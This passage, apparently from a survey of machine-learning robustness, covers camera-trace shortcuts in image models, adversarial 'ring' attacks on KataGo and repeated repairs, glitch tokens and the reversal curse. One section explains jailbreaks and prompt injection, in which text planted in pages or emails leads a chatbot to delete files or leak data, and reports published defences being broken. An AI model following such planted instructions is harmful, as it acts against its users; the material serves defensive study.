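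Models trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, carried the most information. The best could tell six levels of JPEG compression apart with over 80% accuracy. The researchers then covered 95% of each picture to keep the classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. All the caption-trained models still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

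Ramos and colleagues suspected weak augmentation, meaning that developers had not distorted the training pictures enough to hide the traces. A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), proposes a further cause. If pictures of some categories tend to have particular camera or file settings, the traces help predict the label, so training rewards the network for detecting them.

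To test this, the researchers measured the association between category and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-category ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. As expected, models trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the traces. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the two collections also differ in size and variety, and Cramér's V can be above zero by chance when there are many small categories.

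Stojnić and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet category, and recompressed every training picture. Each picture got its category's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, so Cramér's V between category and setting was roughly $p$. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the training set.

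When $p$ was zero, the network's features contained almost no information about JPEG settings. As $p$ rose, they contained more, and accuracy on ordinary test pictures eventually fell. Accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed by the same rule, which is the usual sign of a shortcut. The features also contained more information about resizing and the camera's manufacturer, although the researchers had linked neither to the categories.

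They repeated the test with captions, using pictures from the web collection Re-LAION-2B that still had their camera data. Captions about football, for instance, tended to go with longer focal lengths than captions about plots of land. They drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the association between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V) was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The network trained on the set with the strongest association was the worst at recognising objects and the most easily affected by camera differences, while the network trained on the set with the weakest association recognised objects best.

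To measure distraction, the researchers classified each test picture by its most similar labelled examples. In one condition, the examples of the correct category shared the test picture's JPEG setting and all the others had a different one. The other condition reversed this. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions. That is small for such an extreme setup, so these traces probably cause few errors in ordinary use. The risk is greater when the pictures for a developer's target categories come from different sources, as in the pneumonia study, where the hospital's equipment indicated the likely diagnosis.

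### Does removing one shortcut strengthen others?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to rely on an unknown one, which a test for the known shortcut will miss. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reported this effect on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object are spurious clues to the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one clue increased reliance on the other.

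Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite. They added a linear layer to pretrained encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings. The layer also made the encoders less sensitive to resizing and camera type, which it had not been trained to hide. They separately tried stronger augmentation by changing colours, blurring pictures and turning some grey during training. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. The last three columns show how far each trace could shift accuracy, in percentage points.

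| Mitigation | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Stronger augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Layer that hides JPEG settings | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure reliance. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear classifier in which each clue adds to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts from it when it misleads. Suppose a bird's shape counts for 3 points, the background for 4 and a watermark for 2. If only the background misleads, the score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. If a developer then trains the classifier to ignore the watermark, the score drops to 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong.

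The background still counts for 4 points, as it did before. The classifier looks more dependent on it only because the watermark no longer cancels part of its effect. In the worst case, where both clues mislead, a picture used to score 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 and now scores 3 − 4 = −1. Neutralising the background first would have been better, since the shape outweighs the watermark.

Alavi found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs of birds with artificial backgrounds and watermarks. Training it to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the training covered both the background and the watermark.

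This accounts for some of the Whac-A-Mole effect, but not for why hiding one trace also weakened others. The most likely explanation is that JPEG compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine patterns in the pixels, and that a network detects them with some of the same features. The controlled experiment supports this, because strengthening the JPEG link also made the network more sensitive to resizing. A background and a second object have less in common, so a network can ignore one and still use the other. One of Alavi's tests used eight artificial clues to whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. Neutralising four gave no protection against the other four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only those four were misleading.

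The strength of the remaining clues could matter too. In Alavi's test, each clue agreed with the label 95% of the time, so the remaining clues were still very useful for predicting it. In ordinary ImageNet, the link between JPEG settings and categories is weak, and the layer that hid those settings was not trained on category labels, so its training did not reward finding a replacement clue. To separate these explanations, researchers could link both JPEG settings and resizing strongly to the categories, correct only the JPEG settings, and retrain the network on the labels.

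Stojnić and colleagues measured only camera and file traces, so they may have missed an increase in their encoders' reliance on backgrounds or textures. Their tests on drawings and corrupted photographs give some evidence against a large increase. The added layer improved accuracy for many of the encoders most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels.

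## Attack and repair from Go programs to language models, 2022 to 2026

Wang and Russakovsky could correct a classifier and then measure how much bias remained, because nobody was looking for a way around the correction. A repair against an attacker also has to withstand new attacks, and most of the image defences that auditors examined between 2018 and 2020 did not. The board game Go is useful for studying this problem because the rules determine the winner, so researchers can count how often a repaired program still loses. Language models are harder to test, but their developers also have to repair one weakness while people look for another.

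### A strong program and a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned both by playing against itself. Before each move, KataGo searches through likely continuations, and users set the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back*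 (2026) reported in July that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. Shin said he could not be confident of doing so consistently.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and then versions that used more search.

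The first attacker's training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and the attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had learned, a player gets no credit for territory that still contains enemy stones, even ones that cannot avoid capture. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed while behind on the official count.

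The researchers fixed this weakness with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory the opponent could no longer take. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo's ordinary play remained about as strong as before.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it found a different weakness. The attacker keeps a small group of its stones alive while KataGo builds a chain around them that closes into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

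Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this attacker. The original version lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by 10 points or more. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search is an impractical defence.

These results put a number on what game theorists call exploitability, the most that any opponent could gain against a fixed way of playing:

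$$\max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here $\pi$ is KataGo's way of playing, and $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the share of games that an opponent $\sigma$ wins against it. The value $v$ is the share that one perfect player would win against another, which is one half if they take each colour equally often. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. The true figure could be higher, because a successful attack gives only a lower bound.

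The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo would easily beat those amateurs, so the three form a circle like rock, paper and scissors. Some theorists had expected such circles to become rare among strong players of games like Go. Self-play also seemed to offer protection, because a program that keeps playing itself should find and correct easily exploited weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

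### Other programs and a human attacker

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, share KataGo's ring weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an attacker that loses to amateurs should win almost none of these games by ordinary play.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since repeated the attack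 against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine's success shows that a person can understand the idea behind the attack, which is not true of most adversarial changes to photographs. Both kinds of attack also transfer to systems that the attacker cannot inspect.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, a summary of later work on repairs. Strong players and programs seldom build rings, so self-play produces few examples of them. Large groups can fight in an enormous number of ways, and self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well, but what the network learns from those does not seem to carry over to rings. The attacker's skill lies in steering the game toward rings, deliberately causing a distribution shift.

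Measurements inside the network partly fit this account. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The network's activity was similar for both positions up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Later training on ring positions mainly changed those same channels. These measurements locate the network's response to rings but don't establish what it computes there.

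### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in more examples. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, reports that a network trained this way and released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, even without search.

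The researchers then trained the attacker against the new network for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). The attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The original attack had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train from scratch and had won more than twice as often, so the repair made winning require more computation but did not prevent it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this and two other repairs could work. They began with KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on rings as the May version. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a newly trained ring attacker won 65% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

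Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a shape that normally lets a player capture one back at once. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker had arranged the game so that this rule blocked the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then came back to life. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting well into the superhuman range, and its training used 6% as much computation as the network it beat. It did less well at higher visits, because the mistake becomes visible within two or three moves.

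KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of the repetition rule in force, even though the rule was one of its inputs. The version makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the same shape occurs in ordinary games without causing trouble. The network seems to have learned a shortcut, treating the shape as safe because it nearly always is.

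The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another ring attacker, which used a larger and more oblong ring than the original, won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a network released that May.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developer did not want to spend much of the program's training on rare positions, because its users care about ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea more fully. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the retrained KataGo. In each repair, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play.

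Each repaired network soon beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier attackers. But few reached 100%, even though the attackers played badly. The last attacker won 42% of games against the last network at 65,536 visits. All the attackers used rings, and people would find the differences in size, position and the stones inside trivial. The networks seem to have learned how to handle particular kinds of ring, whereas an amateur who understands one ring can deal with the others.

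Some repaired networks looked more robust than they were. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they were meant to beat. But the researchers trained the ninth attacker for longer, and it beat all the earlier networks, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

They also trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate networks. Using less than 5% of the computation spent on the final network, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training stopped helping. Another new attacker also failed at high visits, whereas the original attack had quickly extended from low to high visits. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection at high visits, but the ninth attacker shows that they did not make the network safe there.

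### A different architecture

All the Go programs that had lost to ring attacks probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive that fails on large groups.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program around a vision transformer, a design in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The architecture therefore can't be the whole cause. The programs all still learned by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues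 consider a likely cause, though they allow that the cause may be deep learning in general.

The table brings the results together. All the attackers were newly trained or retrained against the network in question.

| Repair | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known positions (May 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
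| Known positions (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known positions (May 2024) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
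| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures do not show how the repairs rank, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time and from different starting points. For example, the May 2024 network lost more often at 65,536 visits than the December 2023 one, although it had trained on more attack positions.

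No later repair appears to have withstood an attacker trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most promising result. Its network, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, had an estimated 23.91% chance of losing to a ring attack, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. But these estimates come from 24 published games of the original attack, and KataGo's earlier repairs had also done well against that attacker. KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results against ring attacks.

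### Chatbots that take orders from what they read

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a chatbot to do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the chatbot follows them when it reads the text for the user. If the chatbot can use other software, it may then delete the user's files, send private data to a stranger, or write emails the user never authorised.

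Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of tokens. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, so a well-written database program treats a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. Chatbot developers can mark the trusted parts of the text, or train the model to ignore instructions in the rest. But the model only learns to respect those marks from training examples, much as KataGo learned to judge whether a group is alive, and what it learned can fail on inputs unlike those examples.

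Jailbreaks present a similar difficulty. The developer wants the model to obey the user in most cases and refuse in some, but the same request may be acceptable from one person and dangerous from another, so the text alone isn't enough to separate the two.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

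The low original figures still matter because many would-be attackers may only copy prompts from the internet. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, so they would stop such a person. The repaired networks also give a KataGo user real protection against an opponent who knows only the original trick. But developers would be wrong to take the figures as the success rate of someone who studies the defence first.

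Automated attacks on language models remain slow and expensive, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. A developer can therefore measure progress from one model to the next by the hours of expert work needed to find a new successful attack. A success rate alone does not distinguish a defence that experts break in ten minutes from one that takes them a month. Hours are harder to compare than GPU-days, however, because the testers also gain experience with each model.

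Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended uses than in Go. In Go, the attacker can only place stones or pass, the program far outplays people, and defending well does not conflict with playing well. A chatbot has none of these advantages. The comparison calls for some caution, though, because a language model can read a description of a trick and may recognise it in another form, while KataGo learns only from the positions it trains on, so a developer cannot explain rings to it.

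### What could make the cycle end

Repeated repair would eventually succeed if the set of attacks were small enough to find and train against them all. Some of the Go evidence suggests that this could work. After nine rounds, the final network beat all nine attackers used in its training, including the original one, and most of the reliable attacks belonged to one family. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so if researchers could find attacks much faster, they could train on many more kinds.

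Repair is difficult because there are so many kinds of ring. KataGo's developer points out that rings differ in length, in whether they enclose secure space, in how many free points each group has, and in much else, and that these differences multiply. Ten independent features with two values each would give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of ring. An attacker has little reason to look beyond the first kind that works, so each round of training removes only a few weaknesses. The number becomes manageable only if the network learns what rings have in common, as people do. Training against a population of varied opponents might encourage this better than self-play, in which a program plays a copy with the same blind spots. The range of possible attacks on chatbots is even larger, because a person can phrase one request in countless ways and in any language.

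A proof would end the search for attacks on whatever it covers. The rule about passing came close to this, and it worked because a programmer could state the condition exactly and enforce it outside the network. Proofs also exist for small parts of the game. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that prove whether a group can survive by finding an answer to every relevant move the opponent could make. The programs can ignore moves too far away to affect the group. They could ignore far fewer moves if the group were a ring winding across the board, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

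Developers of chatbots can likewise get firm guarantees outside the model. If the software around a chatbot has no function for sending email, no text that the chatbot reads can cause it to send one. If the software always waits for the user to approve the recipient and message, no text can cause the chatbot to send an email without that approval, although a tired user may approve a bad one. Such limits make the chatbot somewhat less convenient, and they control only what it can do. They can't guarantee that its summary of a web page is honest. A mathematical proof about the model's words would first require an exact definition of a harmful answer, which does not yet exist.

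Where neither exhaustion nor proof is available, a defender can still try to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attacker pays a cost $C$ once to discover a method, then uses it $N$ times before the developer blocks it. Each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and each success is worth $V$. The attack pays when

$$N\,(pV - c) > C$$

With made-up figures of $C$ = $10,000, $c$ = $1, $p$ = 0.9 and $V$ = $50, each attempt earns $44 on average, so the attacker breaks even after about 228 attempts. If a repair halves the success rate and makes discovery four times as expensive, the break-even point rises to about 1,861 attempts. The attack still works, but the attacker loses money if the developer catches it within a thousand attempts.

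Repairs in Go lowered the attackers' win rates in most comparisons and increased the compute needed to train them. More search also helps, but the defender has to run it on every move of every game. At ten million visits per move, KataGo used more than 16,000 times as many as its attacker, which used 600, and still lost most of the games.

Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence truly secure if a GPU cluster could break it within a day. Their standard comes from cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. Neither the Go repairs nor the twelve language-model defences came close to meeting that standard. A lower one may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about train times, because $V$ is small, but not for one that controls a company's payments, where a single successful attack could cover the cost of discovering it.

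The number of uses, $N$, may be the easiest quantity for a developer to reduce. In the Go experiments, the opponent was assumed to be frozen, so an attacker could study it for as long as necessary. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and change the model while an attack is in progress. It can do none of this for a model that people have already downloaded. And if the same method works on several companies' systems, as ring attacks worked on several Go programs, an attacker can still use that method on the other systems after one company repairs its own.

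## Odd failures of language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models also fail on requests that aren't meant as attacks. In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat certain short strings when asked. Later that year, researchers found that a model could learn to name a famous man's mother and still be unable to name her son. Both failures look like confusion about something trivial, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

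### Strings that models could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the first of these failures by accident while sorting the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models into groups with related meanings. The same few strange tokens kept appearing near the centres of the groups, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these tokens, it produced "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan".

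They then tried an instruction-following version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, with 12 wordings of a polite request to repeat a string. It often evaded the request, for example by replying that it couldn't hear. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so the model should have given the same reply every time. For some strings it did not. They guess that several replies were almost equally likely and that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model gave.

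Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that ChatGPT could not repeat reliably. Most were ordinary word fragments that it completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". About 133 made it stall or output something unrelated.

### How a token can miss its training

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the strange tokens had hardly appeared in the text used to train the models. This can happen because developers build the vocabulary separately, usually by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A username that occurs often enough in the sample can get its own token, but it may hardly appear in the training text if the developers select that text more carefully.

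The network represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its embedding keeps its random starting value or shrinks through weight decay, like the sheep-and-goat classifier's unused response to a yellow square.

Many models keep a second table of embeddings for producing output. If $h$ is the network's final internal vector and $v_i$ is the output embedding of token $i$, the probability of that token is

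$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot h}}$$

One training step changes $v_i$ by $-\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, every step is $-\eta\, p_i h$, which pushes $v_i$ away from $h$. The vectors of all the unused tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction, and the model learns never to produce those tokens. When a user asks the model to repeat one, the model receives a nearly meaningless input and has to produce an output that training has suppressed.

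In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used these traces to search for such tokens. They ranked a model's tokens by the length or direction of their embeddings and took the most suspicious 2%. They then prompted the model to repeat each one, and counted it as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. In OLMo, a model with public training data, the ranking closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. A check of OLMo's whole vocabulary found 191 such tokens, over 90% of which were in the 2% shortlist.

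The best evidence for the explanation comes from models that share a vocabulary but trained on different text.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 tested |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo | 178 of 993 tested |

GPT-NeoX has the fewest confirmed glitch tokens, and its developers built its vocabulary from the same collection of text they trained it on. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has nearly 18 times as many. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

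Mismatched text can't be the only factor, though. Google's Gemma 2B and the larger Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but the 2B model had 3,161 confirmed tokens and the 7B model had 800. A larger model, or one with more training, may learn more from a few occurrences.

### Repairing the tokens

By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although Rumbelow and Watkins could still get very strange replies from the GPT-3 version. Patching one model does not prevent similar failures in later models with new vocabularies. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens, as people now call them, from ten models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes "Nameeee", a glitch token that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek treated variously as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

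Glitch tokens were still common in October 2026. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten open models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% for Alibaba's recent Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% for the older Mistral-7B.

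Land and Bartolo had typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. The difference doesn't show that the problem has grown, because the newer definition is much broader and about a fifth of Qwen's failures were on counting alone. Even so, Qwen failed to repeat 16,884 tokens, or 6.8% of its vocabulary. The researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

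In one example, a model given "fort awesome" describes a library of website icons, but when given "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it describes a fort-building game. The model evidently has the information about the library but fails to retrieve it from this token.

An obvious way to repair a glitch token is to delete the rule that merges smaller pieces into it, so that the model receives the pieces instead. In Qwen, this fixed 40.73% of the 29,451 glitch tokens, or about 12,000. But it broke 6.48% of the 218,869 normal tokens, or about 14,200, so the total number of failures rose. Longer tokens are built from shorter ones, so deleting "rastructure" also removes the step that produces "Infrastructure".

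Tang and colleagues instead left the vocabulary alone and looked for the best way to split each glitch token into other, normal tokens. They gave every candidate split a score:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{broken}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

The model answers 12 test questions about the string. $N_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of wrong answers that the split corrects, $N_{\text{broken}}$ is the number of right answers that it makes wrong, $m_+$ is the number of answers that were right before the split, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens.

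Suppose a model originally gets six questions right. A split into three pieces that fixes five answers and spoils one scores 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08. Another three-piece split that fixes four and spoils none scores about 0.33, so the method ranks it higher. The chosen split must also pass separate tests before the software uses it.

This repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens untouched, since the software replaces only the listed ones. It was less successful on practical tasks. In five models, accuracy on questions, copying and code involving glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The list also has to be rebuilt whenever the developer changes the model's weights.

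Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as another current model with glitch tokens. But the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, seems to describe a different fault, in which an unfinished prompt led the model to continue writing as if it were the user.

### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models can do the same. They invented celebrities that no model could already know about and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

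In one group of statements the name always came first, and in another the description did. A third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed. Each group had 900 documents, with 30 facts each worded 30 ways. The researchers then asked new questions about the first two groups.

| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
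|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The model had apparently learned nothing in the reverse direction. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The result was the same with smaller versions of GPT-3, with a model from Meta's Llama family, and with a dataset of 40,000 documents.

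Reordering an instruction had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on instructions that put either the question or the answer to give first, with otherwise identical content. When later asked the questions, the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time if the question had come first in training and less than 7% of the time if the answer had come first.

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for the child of each parent, and GPT-4 was right at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the second test included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the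 parent correctly.

This test is less conclusive than the one with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and the model's training may have discouraged it from giving information about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry, so that training is less likely to be the explanation.

### Why the order matters

Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The training error for the sentence is roughly

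$$-\log P(A) - \log P(B \mid A)$$

and neither term is the probability of A after B. In a consistent system of probabilities, the two directions are linked by Bayes' rule:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely people, each with a 0.001 chance of fitting a certain description. If a learner finds out that the description fits Daphne Barrington with a probability of 0.9, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it refers to her rises from 0.1% to about 47%. GPT-3 showed no detectable rise. Nothing in next-token training makes a model's predictions from name to description agree with its predictions from description to name.

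Later experiments support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. On the same reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to separate word order from the meaning of the relation. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions, so the study attributes the failure to word order rather than difficulty with inverse relations such as "husband" and "wife".

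More text from the web doesn't solve the problem by itself, because most facts are rare and may occur in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once in reverse order with names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% with a different change to the training data.

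These repairs may not make the model store a fact the way a person does. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that could answer in both directions. They found little evidence that the models stored a single fact usable either way, and the forward and reverse versions seemed to be stored separately. Training also had to include examples in which the model predicted the name it would later need to recall.

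### The same fact as a multiple-choice question

Newer models do much better on reverse questions, but they still tend to do worse on them than on direct questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a recall rate of 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Every model tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower rate on reverse questions. The questions were about facts from ordinary training text, which may state them in both orders, so this test is easier than Berglund and colleagues' test with invented celebrities.

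The study then tested the same facts with multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The study concludes that the models store the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it.

Another possible explanation is that the model works forwards from each option, since a list of answers includes the celebrity's name. Asked which of four actors is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model needs only to recall who Tom Cruise's mother is. The multiple-choice result would then be compatible with models storing facts in one direction, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' measurements suggest they do. Either way, a developer who tested a model only with multiple-choice questions would miss a weakness that users would still encounter when they asked the question without answer options.

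### Counting letters

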